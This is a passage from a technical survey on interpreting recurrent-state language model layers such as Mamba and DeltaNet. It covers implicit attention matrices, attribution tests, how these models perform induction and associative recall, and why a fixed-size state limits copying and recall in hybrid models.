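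Ali and colleagues plotted the matrices of a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model next to the attention patterns of a Transformer of similar size. They found the two similar, with links between distant tokens appearing in the deeper layers of both. But for Mamba they plotted rescaled absolute values, which removes the signs and the overall size, two of the main ways its matrices differ from softmax attention. They also proved that one Mamba channel can express anything a single attention head can, but the proof drops the softmax, so the result is about linear attention.

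### Gates, convolutions and RWKV

The matrix of Ali and colleagues covers only the state update and leaves out the Mamba layer's short convolution, activation function and gate. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes them. The convolution is already a matrix of fixed weights on nearby tokens. The gate multiplies each position's output by a number, so it can be written as a diagonal matrix. The activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so it can be written as a diagonal matrix of sigmoid values. Multiplying these three matrices with the state-update matrix gives one matrix for the whole layer.

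To see which parts mattered, they built heatmaps for an image classifier and measured how well these picked out the object in a picture:

- the full matrix labelled 79.6% of pixels correctly;
- without the activation function, 79.3%;
- without the gate, 75.1%;
- with the state update alone, 72.4%;
- without the convolution, 70.0%.

Adding the gate but not the convolution did worse than using the state update alone, so a more complete matrix is not always better.

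Wolf and colleagues applied the same method to several other recurrent layers, including Griffin, RetNet and RWKV. Unlike the layers in the table, the RWKV layer they treat divides by a sum, so its weights are positive and add up to one, as in softmax, until a gate rescales the result. However, the score of an earlier token depends only on that token's key and its distance from the reading token. The reading token can change how much weight it gives itself and how much of the result passes the gate, but not the proportions among earlier tokens. The layer therefore has nothing corresponding to a query, even though its matrix can look very much like an attention pattern.

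In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) object to this treatment of the activation function. After the convolution, SiLU receives a mixture of several tokens, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs, so if the convolution has blended "Harry" and "Potter", the output has no exact split between them. Treating the sigmoid as a fixed multiplier gives the right total, but the multiplier depends on both tokens. They apply SiLU to each token's part separately and accept a small error. They also trained a version of Mamba without this SiLU, in which the split is exact, and report that it performed as well.

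### From an exact matrix to an explanation

The first argument for using these matrices as attention patterns is that multiplying the matrix by the layer's inputs reproduces its outputs exactly. This is true of the state update, but it is a weak property because the weights may depend on the inputs. For example, $x^2$ can be written as a weight of $x$ applied to an input of $x$, but writing it this way doesn't explain squaring. The matrix is one correct way to write the computation, and other correct ways can credit different tokens.

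As with softmax patterns, a large weight in the matrix doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the value vector may be small. One version of Pitorro and Treviso's method therefore measures the size of the whole contribution instead of the weight alone.

A layer with a thousand or more channels has too many matrices to inspect individually, so most studies average them. The average is reliable only if the channels agree, because weights of 1 and −1 in two channels average to zero even though both channels moved information.

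The most serious problem is that the matrix shows how much each token contributes to an output, but a token can also affect the output by changing the weights of other tokens. Suppose the layer takes a large step at a full stop and clears its state. If the next gate lets through little of the full stop's own content, its column in the matrix is nearly empty, even though it is the reason every earlier token has a weight near zero. The full stop has this effect through the fading factors, and the matrix doesn't show which tokens determined them.

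The matrix computed for a recurrent layer accurately shows how much each token contributed to an output on one text, but it doesn't explain why a token got the weight it did or predict what would happen if the text changed. In a softmax head, a weight depends on the query, the key and the other keys in the softmax. In a recurrent layer, the weight between the second "Harry" and the earlier "Potter" depends on the gates of every token in between, and in Gated DeltaNet on their keys too.

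### Tests of faithfulness

Attribution methods score how much each input token contributed to a model's prediction. To test these scores, researchers remove the highest-scoring tokens first and check whether the prediction degrades quickly, then remove the lowest-scoring tokens first and check that it changes little.

Ali and colleagues ran such tests on image classifiers, combining the hidden matrices with methods designed for Transformers. With the simplest method, which uses the averaged weights directly, blacking out the highest-scoring patches hurt the Mamba model more than the Transformer. Blacking out the lowest-scoring patches also hurt it more, which counts against the maps, though Ali and colleagues suggest that the Mamba model may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches in general. The fuller matrix of Wolf and colleagues did better on both tests of the same Mamba model. Its advantage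 was smaller on language models, at about 2% on one measure and over 10% on another.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different requirement, that the tokens' scores add up to the model's output. Standard backward propagation of relevance breaks this in three parts of a Mamba layer. At the gate, for example, it doubles the total by giving full credit to both of the factors being multiplied. The main repair treats the fading, writing and reading parameters as constants, which amounts to holding the hidden matrix fixed. On a film-review task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.25 and the attribution method of Ali and colleagues scored 0.63, where higher is better and random attributions scored −0.11. On images, the two methods scored 4.7 and 2.7, and MambaLRP's score fell to 0.14 without the repair to the state update.

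Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got their best results by ignoring tokens' influence through the gates. This may be because that influence is small in short classification texts, or because the deletion test is bad at detecting it.

Pitorro and Treviso got a different ranking from a test with a known answer. They trained Mamba models to copy random strings, so the information for each copied token must come from its original. They measured how well each method's scores separated the original from the other tokens (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). For Mamba-2, their own method scored 0.98 and the hidden matrices 0.79. For the original Mamba, their method scored 0.88, the hidden matrices 0.84, and MambaLRP 0.40, which is below chance. Both groups tested their own method against rivals, and neither included the fuller matrix of Wolf and colleagues. Their tasks also differ, since MambaLRP explains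 a final prediction across all layers and was not designed to align tokens. Still, the disagreement is large enough that a good deletion-test score should not count as proof that a method finds the tokens a Mamba model reads from.

Two newer methods drop the fixed matrix and compare two runs of the model. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks the context tokens, measures how much the probability of a given response changes, and divides that change among the tokens. When two factors change together, such as a weight and a value, it splits their joint effect equally between them. Its rules for Gated DeltaNet let keys, values, queries and gates all change at once, so a token also gets credit for its effect through a gate. On the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, it beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. However, it scores tokens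 for a whole response and gives no pattern for a single layer.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) also compares against a reference input, in the image model VMamba, and reports better deletion scores than MambaLRP. In its ablations, changing how joint effects were divided changed the resulting maps. The equal split in DeltaTrace is likewise a convention, even though its scores add up exactly.

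### Using the maps to design an initialization

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, used the maps to improve a model rather than explain one. They trained a small Mamba to copy 50-character strings, but its learning stalled. Its maps, averaged over channels, showed that its layers used only recent characters. When they replaced one of the eight layers with a softmax attention layer, the model copied perfectly, even on strings twice as long as those in training, and that layer's attention from each copied character was concentrated on its source.

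They then set the initial weights of Mamba layers so that the maps would look more like this line. When the fading factors are close to 1, the layer keeps old tokens. When the step sizes are also close to 1, every channel has the same matrix, and the layer nearly becomes linear attention. They also made the matrices that produce queries and keys similar at the start, so that tokens with similar vectors match. In Mamba-2, they set the short convolution to pass its input through unchanged.

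With this initialization, a four-layer Mamba learned within a few hundred training steps to copy strings twice as long as those in training with reasonable accuracy. Earlier work had needed tens of thousands of steps. In Mamba-2, a state of size 32 with the new initialization did about as well as one of size 512 with the usual initialization. At least part of Mamba's poor recall therefore came from training rather than state size. The models still failed on strings much longer than their training strings.

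Trockman and colleagues also looked for the same structure in a pretrained 48-layer Mamba. For each layer, they copied its weights into all twelve layers of a new model. Some layers' weights made learning to copy much easier, and these layers tended to have little fading and similar query and key matrices. Ordinary training on text had thus produced the features that the maps had suggested.

The channel-averaged map did show how far back a layer can reach, which matters for recall. The evidence that matching queries and keys matters is weaker. In the original Mamba, only reducing the fading had a clear effect, and matching the query and key matrices barely helped. A Mamba layer with the new initialization also isn't equivalent to the linear attention that its map resembles. When Trockman and colleagues replaced it with real linear attention of the same state size, copying got somewhat worse.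 Widening the linear attention from 32 to 1,024 dimensions barely helped, while doubling Mamba's state to 64 improved copying substantially.

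## Induction without attention heads

Recurrent-state layers can complete a repeated pattern without attention heads. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on an induction task with 16 symbols and sequences of 256 tokens, then tested them on longer sequences. Mamba solved the task perfectly at about a million tokens, 4,000 times the training length, while no other model generalized beyond twice the training length. Gu and Dao tested the softmax attention models only up to 16,384 tokens because longer sequences needed too much memory.

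This shows that Mamba can do induction, but not how. In a Transformer, researchers would look for induction heads, and the usual test for those requires an attention pattern.

### Two definitions of induction

The attention-based definition is the prefix-matching test of Olsson and colleagues. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives it as a formula, for a prompt in which a sequence of $N = 1000$ common tokens appears twice:

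$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} a_{N+j-1,\,j}$$

Position $N+j-1$ holds the second copy of the token just before position $j$, so in "Harry Potter … Harry" the score uses the weight from the second "Harry" to "Potter". A head that always put all its weight there would score 1. The same study removes heads by overwriting their attention scores, so both its measurement and its ablation require a layer that has attention scores.

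Putting the weights of an implicit attention matrix into the formula would give a score with no fixed scale, because the weights themselves have no fixed scale.

The second definition describes what the model does with the information, and it has two steps:

1. Binding: at some token before the query arrives, the model combines information about a key with information about its value.
2. Lookup: when the key appears again, the model retrieves the value bound to it.

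Induction can be defined as binding a key to the value that follows it, then looking up that value when the key appears again. If "Harry" is the key and "Potter" is the value, a Transformer's previous-token head does the binding and its induction head does the lookup. This definition doesn't mention attention weights, so it also applies to layers that have none. Researchers can test whether a token's activation holds the binding by copying that activation into a run whose context lacks the first "Harry". If it does, the model should answer "Potter" again.

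A mechanism can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. In the GPT-2 mechanism that passes on a position instead of a token, the induction head attends to "Potter", so it scores high, but the vector at "Potter" never contains anything about "Harry", so nothing is bound before the query. Conversely, a recurrent-state layer can bind and look up without having an attention pattern to score.

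### Associative recall in seven architectures

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used transplants to find where small models of different designs do the two steps. Their main task is associative recall, in which the model reads key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must return that key's value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

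Each sequence had 32 pairs, drawn from 8,192 symbols, with separate sets of symbols for keys and values. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on about 100,000 sequences, counting only the prediction of the answer towards the loss. They varied the length of the models' vectors from 16 to 256 entries and tried a range of learning rates for each design. The seven designs were:

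- softmax attention;
- Mamba;
- DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule but has no forget gate;
- Based, which has a layer of short convolution followed by a layer of linear attention;
- BaseConv, which has only convolutions;
- H3 and Hyena, two predecessors of Mamba.

The researchers first measured the probability each trained model gave to the right answer. They then corrupted the relevant key in the context, for example by turning "C 3" into "X 3", but kept the query at the end as "C", so the model had almost no way to find the answer. Finally, they ran the corrupted sequence again, replacing the second layer's input at one position (the key, the value or the query) with the corresponding vector from the intact run.

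If a transplant at the value restores the answer, the first layer must have already moved information about "C" to the "3" that follows it, and the second layer does the lookup, as in a Transformer's two-layer induction. If a transplant at the query restores the answer, the first layer has already retrieved what the query needs, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. If only a transplant at the key restores the answer, the first layer has moved nothing, and the second layer performs the whole task.

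The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with vectors of 256 entries.

| Design | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
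| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based did slightly better with 128-entry vectors (98.9%), and DeltaNet with 64-entry vectors (85.3%). BaseConv and H3 essentially failed to learn the task, so their restorations mean little. In the other five designs, one transplant restored almost everything and the other two restored nothing. Softmax attention and Based used induction across two layers, and the other three used direct retrieval. The one exception was a Mamba model with 32-entry vectors, where the transplant at the key worked, so the second layer did the retrieval.

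Arora and colleagues trained one-layer models, which ruled out another explanation for a successful transplant at the query. Restoring the query's vector would also restore the answer if the first layer found only the position of the earlier "C", as in the GPT-2 mechanism, and the second layer then fetched the next token. The designs that used direct retrieval did about as well with one layer as with two, and one-layer Mamba was more accurate than the two-layer version (96.3% against 91.3%). Softmax attention and Based failed with one layer.

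Softmax attention also needed position embeddings. Without them, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%, because a head that binds each value to the key before it must identify the preceding token. The recurrent designs didn't need position embeddings and generally did worse with them. This fits the Jamba developers' decision to leave positional encoding out of their model, which has Mamba layers.

### The convolution binds and the state retrieves

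It is surprising that one Mamba layer is enough for induction, given its update rule. At each token, the layer adds the product of a key and a value to its state, and it computes both from the same vector. If the vector at "3" contained only "3", the layer could store "3" under "3", but not under "C".

The short convolution solves this by mixing each token with the few before it. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba models with convolutions narrower than the usual four tokens. Models with a width of one, or with no convolution, failed to learn associative recall. Performance jumped at a width of two, which is just enough to connect each value to the key directly before it. The Based architecture also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one. But a short convolution may not be sufficient, since Hyena has one and still reached only 30%.

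Another experiment tested the convolution's role by corrupting the key and then replacing the convolution's output at one token with its output from the intact run. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task well enough to test, restoring the output of the first layer's convolution at the next key recovered the answer. In "A 2 C 3 F", for example, the next key after "C 3" is "F". The convolution is four tokens wide, so at "F" it covers "2 C 3 F". Its output there contains both "C" and "3", and the layer writes them into the state together. In the tenth model, this binding happened at the value, in the second layer.

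In nearly all these Mamba models, the convolution does the binding and the state does only the lookup. Both steps happen inside one layer, so the binding didn't show up in the first set of transplants, which changed only what passes between layers. Arora and colleagues first concluded that Mamba doesn't use induction, but revised this after looking inside the layer.

Their revised definition excludes few mechanisms besides the position-based one, because any model that solves associative recall has to bring a key and its value together somewhere. The more informative finding is which component binds them and at which token.

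Binding at the next key also requires a convolution at least three tokens wide, since a width of two would cover only "3 F". The models with a width of two still learned the task, so they presumably bind at the value. This is untested, because the transplants inside the convolution covered models of different sizes and learning rates but not different widths.

### Keys and values at varying distances

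A fixed filter works well in associative recall because the key is always next to its value. In natural language, related words are rarely a fixed distance apart. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to connect "chicken" with "John", and the distance between them would be greater if the sentence said "John decided to have some chicken".

Arora and colleagues therefore built a second task, Associative Treecall, from a randomly generated grammar. Each rule rewrites one symbol as a string of up to five others, and the last symbol in the string is the parent of the rest. The model reads a sequence generated from the grammar, then one symbol, and must return that symbol's parent. The number of tokens between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model can't rely on relative position.

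Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task at every size. The restoration results mostly followed the earlier pattern. Softmax attention and Based bound at the value, as did BaseConv, which could learn this task. The remaining designs used direct retrieval. The results were less clean than before because the grammar makes some pairs more common than others, so models could sometimes guess the answer even with a corrupted key.

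Without its short convolution, Mamba did slightly worse but still learned the task. With vectors of 256 entries, it scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based and 89.7% for BaseConv, which kept their convolutions. In the transplants, restoring the vector at the value now brought back most of the performance, so these Mamba models had learned two-layer induction, as a Transformer does. The first layer's state carried information about the child symbol to its parent, and the second layer used that information for the lookup. The state can therefore bind as well as retrieve, at least when the model has no convolution.

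It isn't clear why the same change made Mamba fail at associative recall. One possible reason is that the tree task uses only 20 symbols instead of 8,192, so the first layer has far fewer possibilities to carry forward. Another is that common pairs in the grammar may give the model something to learn from early in training, before it has a working mechanism. Arora and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

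A check for memorization kept 20% of the grammar's possible pairs out of training. All designs did much worse on the unseen pairs. Softmax attention dropped from 95.6% to 68.1%, and Mamba generalized less well than softmax attention but better than most other designs. The mechanisms were largely the same on seen and unseen pairs, so neither induction nor direct retrieval is simply a form of memorization.

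### The induction circuit in a trained Mamba

These models were tiny and trained only on a single artificial task. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for an induction circuit in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model trained on ordinary text. Their prompts were random tokens with the pattern A B … A, with the two copies of A 8 to 128 tokens apart. They used path patching, a form of transplant in which the changed activation can affect the output only through routes the researcher chooses.

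They worked backwards from the answer in three stages. First, they ran the model on a prompt with another token, B′, in place of B, and transplanted each layer's state from just before the second A into the original run. Then they did the same with the input to the state at individual tokens, and finally with the input to the convolution. For the last stage, they also used prompts with another token in place of the first A. The table shows where each transplant had its main effect.

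| What they replaced | Prompt it came from | Where it mattered | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state just before the second A | B replaced | Layer 17 | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| The input to layer 17's state | B replaced | The token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| The input to layer 17's convolution | B replaced | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| The input to layer 17's convolution | First A replaced | First A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

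These effects are large, since a drop of 10 in a token's logit cuts its odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit by a factor of about 22,000. Layer 17 accounted for most of the effect, but replacing the state of layer 20 also lowered the logit by 0.7 to 2.0, and replacing that of layer 12 lowered it by about 2 when the two copies of A were 64 or 128 tokens apart.

In layer 17, as in most of the small models, the convolution gathers A and B at the token after B, and the layer writes them into its state there. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. Replacing the input to the state at B changed the logit by 0.01 at most. They found that information about each name also entered the state at the token after the name in a second task, where the model must identify the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to".

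The researchers don't know why Mamba binds A and B one token after B. The convolution already covers both tokens at B, so the layer could bind them there. The delay is probably not an accident of one training run, since it appeared in a model trained on text and in nine of the ten small models that Arora and colleagues examined, which were trained from scratch on a different task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is reasonable under the functional definition, since both combine neighbouring tokens, store the result and retrieve it later. But a Transformer needs heads in two layers, while Mamba can do the same work in one. They note that their comparison is qualitative, and they studied the circuit in only one small model.

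The off-by-one motif creates another problem for the attention-based induction score. When the score is computed from the implicit attention matrix of layer 17's state update, it uses the weight on B, but the layer writes the pair into its state at the next token. The score could therefore be close to zero in the layer that matters most for induction. A matrix that also includes the convolution would shift some of the weight back to A and B, so the score would depend on the choice of matrix.

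### Similar states at repeated positions

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, offer weaker evidence for induction in Mamba. They gave the model sequences containing repeated passages and measured the cosine similarity between its recurrent states at matching positions (1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular). They describe the similarity as high and conclude that Mamba recognizes repeated patterns effectively.

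Similar states at matching positions in a repeated passage don't show that a layer looks anything up. The model has just read the same tokens at both positions, and a state that fades over time mostly reflects recent tokens, so the states would be similar even if the layer kept only a short summary of the latest words. Mohan and colleagues ran no transplant or ablation to test whether the model uses this similarity to predict the next token.

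They also report that Mamba needs longer contexts than a Transformer before induction emerges, because the size of its state grows as the context repeats. But a state that accumulates tokens can grow without induction. Wang and colleagues' path patching results also fit poorly with this claim. In a Mamba model of the same size, replacing layer 17's state had about the same effect whether the two copies of A were 8 or 128 tokens apart.

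### From DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet

No experiment in this section used Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent-state layer of Qwen3-Next. The closest layer tested was DeltaNet, which has the same delta rule. Arora and colleagues' results show that a single DeltaNet layer can learn to bind keys to values and look them up, but its scores were erratic. It reached 85.3% with vectors of 64 entries, 55.5% with 128 and 84.8% with 256. A larger model shouldn't be less able to store 32 pairs, so the drop at 128 probably reflects a training failure. The gap between DeltaNet and Mamba is therefore weak evidence that either update rule is better.

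It is also unclear which part of DeltaNet does the binding, because Arora and colleagues transplanted convolution outputs only in Mamba. Like Mamba, DeltaNet writes each value under a key that it computes at the same token, so it would need some way to mix in the previous token to solve the task in one layer. A short convolution is the most likely candidate, but this can't be confirmed from the paper because its list of model settings doesn't include DeltaNet.

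Gated DeltaNet computes its queries, keys and values with a short convolution, so a Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3-Next has the parts it needs to bind "Harry" to "Potter". This doesn't show that the layer uses them this way.

The first is the forget gate, which DeltaNet lacks. A binding in Gated DeltaNet fades with every later token whose gate is below 1, so a layer might bind a pair correctly and still lose it before the query arrives. The small models had to keep 32 pairs for well under a hundred tokens, while a hybrid may have to retrieve a name from many thousands of tokens back.

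The second reason is that Gated DeltaNet computes its write strength from the current token's vector, without the convolution. In Mamba, the step size that controls the write depends on the convolution's output, which includes the preceding tokens. If a Gated DeltaNet layer bound pairs one token late, as Mamba does, the strength of the write for "Harry Potter" would depend on the vector at the token after "Potter". That vector might contain information about the name if lower layers had put it there, but in the first layer it would not. Gated DeltaNet may therefore be more likely to bind at "Potter" itself.

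The third reason is training. The small models had only one kind of layer, or two in Based, and only the answer to the lookup counted towards the loss. The recurrent layers of a DeltaNet or Mamba model had to learn the lookup because nothing else could do it. In Qwen3-Next, every fourth layer uses softmax attention, which could do the lookup instead. The recurrent layers might then do only the binding, much as the convolution layer in Based prepares the values for the linear-attention layer above it, or they might contribute nothing to induction.

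Transplants like those done in Mamba could distinguish these cases in a hybrid. An experimenter would have to restore the convolution's output at both "Potter" and the next token, because testing only at "Potter" would have missed the binding in Mamba-130M.

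## Copying from a state of fixed size

A recurrent-state layer can bind "Potter" to "Harry" and look it up later, but its state has room for a limited number of such pairs. Whether the limit matters depends on the task. In copying, the model must reproduce a whole passage from its context, such as a 40-character serial number. In associative recall, it must return the value for a single key, but it doesn't know which key until the end. When the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the answer comes from its weights, where it was stored during training, rather than from the context.

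The size of the state limits a model's ability to copy and recall earlier text, but not how many facts it can learn in training. Those facts are stored in the weights, which stay the same for every text and can number in the billions even when the state is small.

### Why copying needs a large state

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved the limit for copying in *Repeat After Me* (2024). In their task, a model reads $L$ tokens drawn at random from an alphabet of size $D$, then a marker, and must output the same tokens in order. The proof assumes only that the model has a finite set $S$ of possible states, a rule for computing the next state from the current state and the next token, and a rule for turning a state into an output. It holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so it covers Mamba, linear attention, DeltaNet and any stack of such layers.

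After the marker, the model reads nothing except its own output. What it writes therefore depends only on its state at the marker. If two strings lead to the same state, the model writes the same output for both, and that output can be correct for only one of them. So the model can copy at most $|S|$ of the $D^L$ possible strings, and its error rate is at least

$$1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

For example, there are 64 three-letter strings over the alphabet A, B, C, D, and telling them apart takes 6 bits. A 4-bit state has only 16 possible values, so the model can copy at most 16 of the 64 strings, or 25%, no matter how it is trained.

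### Why recalling one value needs it too

To recall a value correctly, the model needs to have stored all the values, even though it outputs only one, because the query comes last. Suppose the three letters are the values of three keys, as in "1 B 2 D 3 A", and the model then reads one of the keys. Any two different lists differ at some key. If both lists led to the same state, the model would give the same answer for that key in both cases, and one answer would be wrong. A model that never errs therefore needs a separate state for each of the 64 lists, which again takes 6 bits.

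In *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024), Wen, Dang and Lyu extended this argument to long contexts. They imagine one person running the model on the list and sending the resulting state to a second person, who has the query and finishes the run. The first person doesn't know the query, so the state must contain essentially the whole list to work for every possible query.

They conclude that if a model's state grows more slowly than the context length $n$, then for large enough $n$ the model cannot solve associative recall, return the token at a given position, or decide whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. Writing out intermediate steps before answering doesn't help, because the model computes those steps from the same state. A Transformer with a fixed number of parameters can solve all three tasks if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of $n$.

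The theorem concerns perfect recall, and a model that is allowed to make mistakes can do much better on recall than on copying. In the example, a model with a 4-bit state can store the first two letters exactly and guess the third. It then copies 25% of strings correctly and answers 75% of queries correctly. Wen and colleagues stress that recurrent models can retrieve from contexts whose length is proportional to their state size.

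The theorem is also consistent with Gu and Dao's finding that Mamba solved an induction task at a million tokens. Their task had 16 symbols, so a model needed to remember at most one successor for each symbol, which takes 64 bits regardless of sequence length.

### Failures on texts that would fit

Actual states are large compared with these limits. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the state of one MiniMax-01 lightning layer, which has a million or so numbers, could hold about a million tokens if each number has 16 bits.

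Yet recurrent models fail on much shorter texts. Jelassi and colleagues trained Mamba models and Transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the Mamba models. When models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the Transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

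Jelassi and colleagues found the same difference between pretrained Mamba models and Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text. In phone books of 70 or more entries, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model found the right number more often than a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, although Mamba models generally predict ordinary text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. The researchers also asked the models to copy natural text with its words shuffled, which makes it harder to compress. Even the largest Mamba model never copied a 300-token string correctly.

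Another experiment changed only the position of the query. The model had to find a short query sequence in a string and return the tokens that followed it. When the query came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the query came first, Mamba generalized perfectly to longer strings, because it could keep the query in its state and ignore everything that didn't match. Mamba can therefore do the matching, but it struggles when it must store a long text before receiving the query.

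Part of the gap comes from training, since Trockman and colleagues' initialization let small Mamba models copy longer strings. Another part probably comes from Mamba using far more space to store pairs than the theoretical minimum.

### Recall as hashing

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out this storage scheme in a one-layer Mamba without the gate, the activation functions or the fading. This leaves linear attention after a two-token convolution, which pairs each value with the key before it, as in the models of the previous section.

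With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the most direct way to store key-value pairs is a table with a row for every possible key and a column for every possible value. It would have about a million entries, almost all of them zero. Mamba stores a compressed version in a state of $D \times N$ numbers. It represents each value by a vector of $D$ numbers and each key by a vector of $N$ numbers, and for every pair it adds the outer product of the two vectors to the state.

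This works because a space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of dimensions needed to keep a set of vectors nearly perpendicular grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, looking up a key returns the right value plus a small error from every other stored pair, like the interference between overlapping keys in linear attention. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that computes a compact address from each key.

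The errors partly cancel because their signs vary. Assuming they behave like random noise, Koren and colleagues derived the probability that a model recalls the right value:

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

Here $N_f$ is the number of pairs in the context, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The constant $a$ is 1 when the text ends in a single query and about 5/4 when it contains several.

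For $D = 64$, $N = 16$ and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula predicts 97% accuracy with 16 pairs, 81% with 32 and 44% with 64. Vocabulary size matters much less, as increasing it to 50,000 lowers the prediction for 16 pairs only to 84%. For reliable recall, $N \times D$ must grow in proportion to $N_f \ln V$. Koren and colleagues also proved that no model with a fixed-size state can do better than this kind of growth.

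Mamba still uses much more space than the minimum. Writing out 16 pairs takes about 320 bits, at 10 bits per token, while a state of 64 × 16 numbers occupies 32,768 bits at 32-bit precision. This inefficiency may be one reason Mamba fails to copy texts that would in principle fit in its state.

Koren and colleagues tested both the mechanism and the formula. To test the mechanism, they compared products of a trained model's weight matrices with those of a circuit they had designed by hand. These products are the same in models that compute the same thing, even when the individual matrices differ. The products had the predicted structure, in which the model compares the query with the token before each stored value and returns the matching value. When they projected the state back onto the vocabulary, they recovered the list of pairs in the context. When they removed the convolution, recall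 went from nearly perfect to complete failure.

To test the formula, they trained models with many combinations of $D$ and $N$. For each combination, they reported the best result from several random starts, to measure what a model can store rather than how easily training finds the solution. The accuracies fell on a single curve that closely followed the formula. The formula also held for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000. In models with several layers, accuracy depended on the number of layers multiplied by $N$, so more layers can compensate for smaller states.

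The evidence is weaker for real language models. A full Mamba layer, with its gate and activation functions, followed the same curve only after the researchers adjusted $a$ to about half its theoretical value. In pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew and the largest model did best, which matches the theory only qualitatively. Koren and colleagues leave DeltaNet to future work, and the delta rule's corrections may change how the errors add up.

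### More softmax layers improve recall

A softmax layer avoids the capacity limit by keeping a separate key and value for every token. Wen and colleagues proved that adding a single Transformer layer to the end of a recurrent model lets it, in principle, solve any problem solvable in polynomial time, if the model may write out intermediate steps. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

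*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* measured how much softmax attention helps in practice across 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. Each model combines one of six kinds of recurrent-state layer with softmax attention, in different ratios. The paper reports recall on RULER, a set of long-context retrieval tests, only for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, because the smaller ones could hardly do the tasks. The recall averages in the table cover four of the designs: DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, GLA and HGRN-2. The language scores are averages over six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, and include all six designs and both sizes.

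| Recurrent layers per softmax layer | Recall, average | Recall, Gated DeltaNet | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax layers | 0.256 | 0.356 | 0.472 |
| 24 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.476 |
| 12 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.390 | 0.425 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.436 | 0.479 |

Recall improved by more than half from the purely recurrent models to the 3:1 hybrids, while the language scores hardly changed. A developer who chose the ratio using ordinary benchmarks would therefore see little reason to add softmax layers.

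The paper's abstract reports that recall improves particularly below a ratio of 3:1, but the only model tested there was a full Transformer, which scored 0.423. Most of the gain in the table came at higher ratios, from adding the first softmax layers and from going from 12:1 to 6:1. The individual results are also noisy. DeltaNet scored 0.417 at 24:1 but 0.352 at 12:1, even though the 12:1 model had more softmax attention. The models had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, so the best ratio for longer texts may be different.

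The kind of recurrent layer also matters. RetNet, which fades its state at a fixed rate, had almost no recall even with softmax layers added. If softmax attention alone were responsible for recall, the choice of recurrent layer should not matter this much. The paper treats RetNet as equivalent to lightning attention, yet MiniMax's hybrid did well on a retrieval test at a similar size. This may be because MiniMax's layers do not fade their state.

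### Where the softmax layers sit

Changing the ratio of layers also changes their positions in the stack. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, a 2026 workshop paper, deliberately varied the position of softmax attention across hybrids of 340 million parameters. The researchers also trained purely recurrent models and Transformers for comparison.

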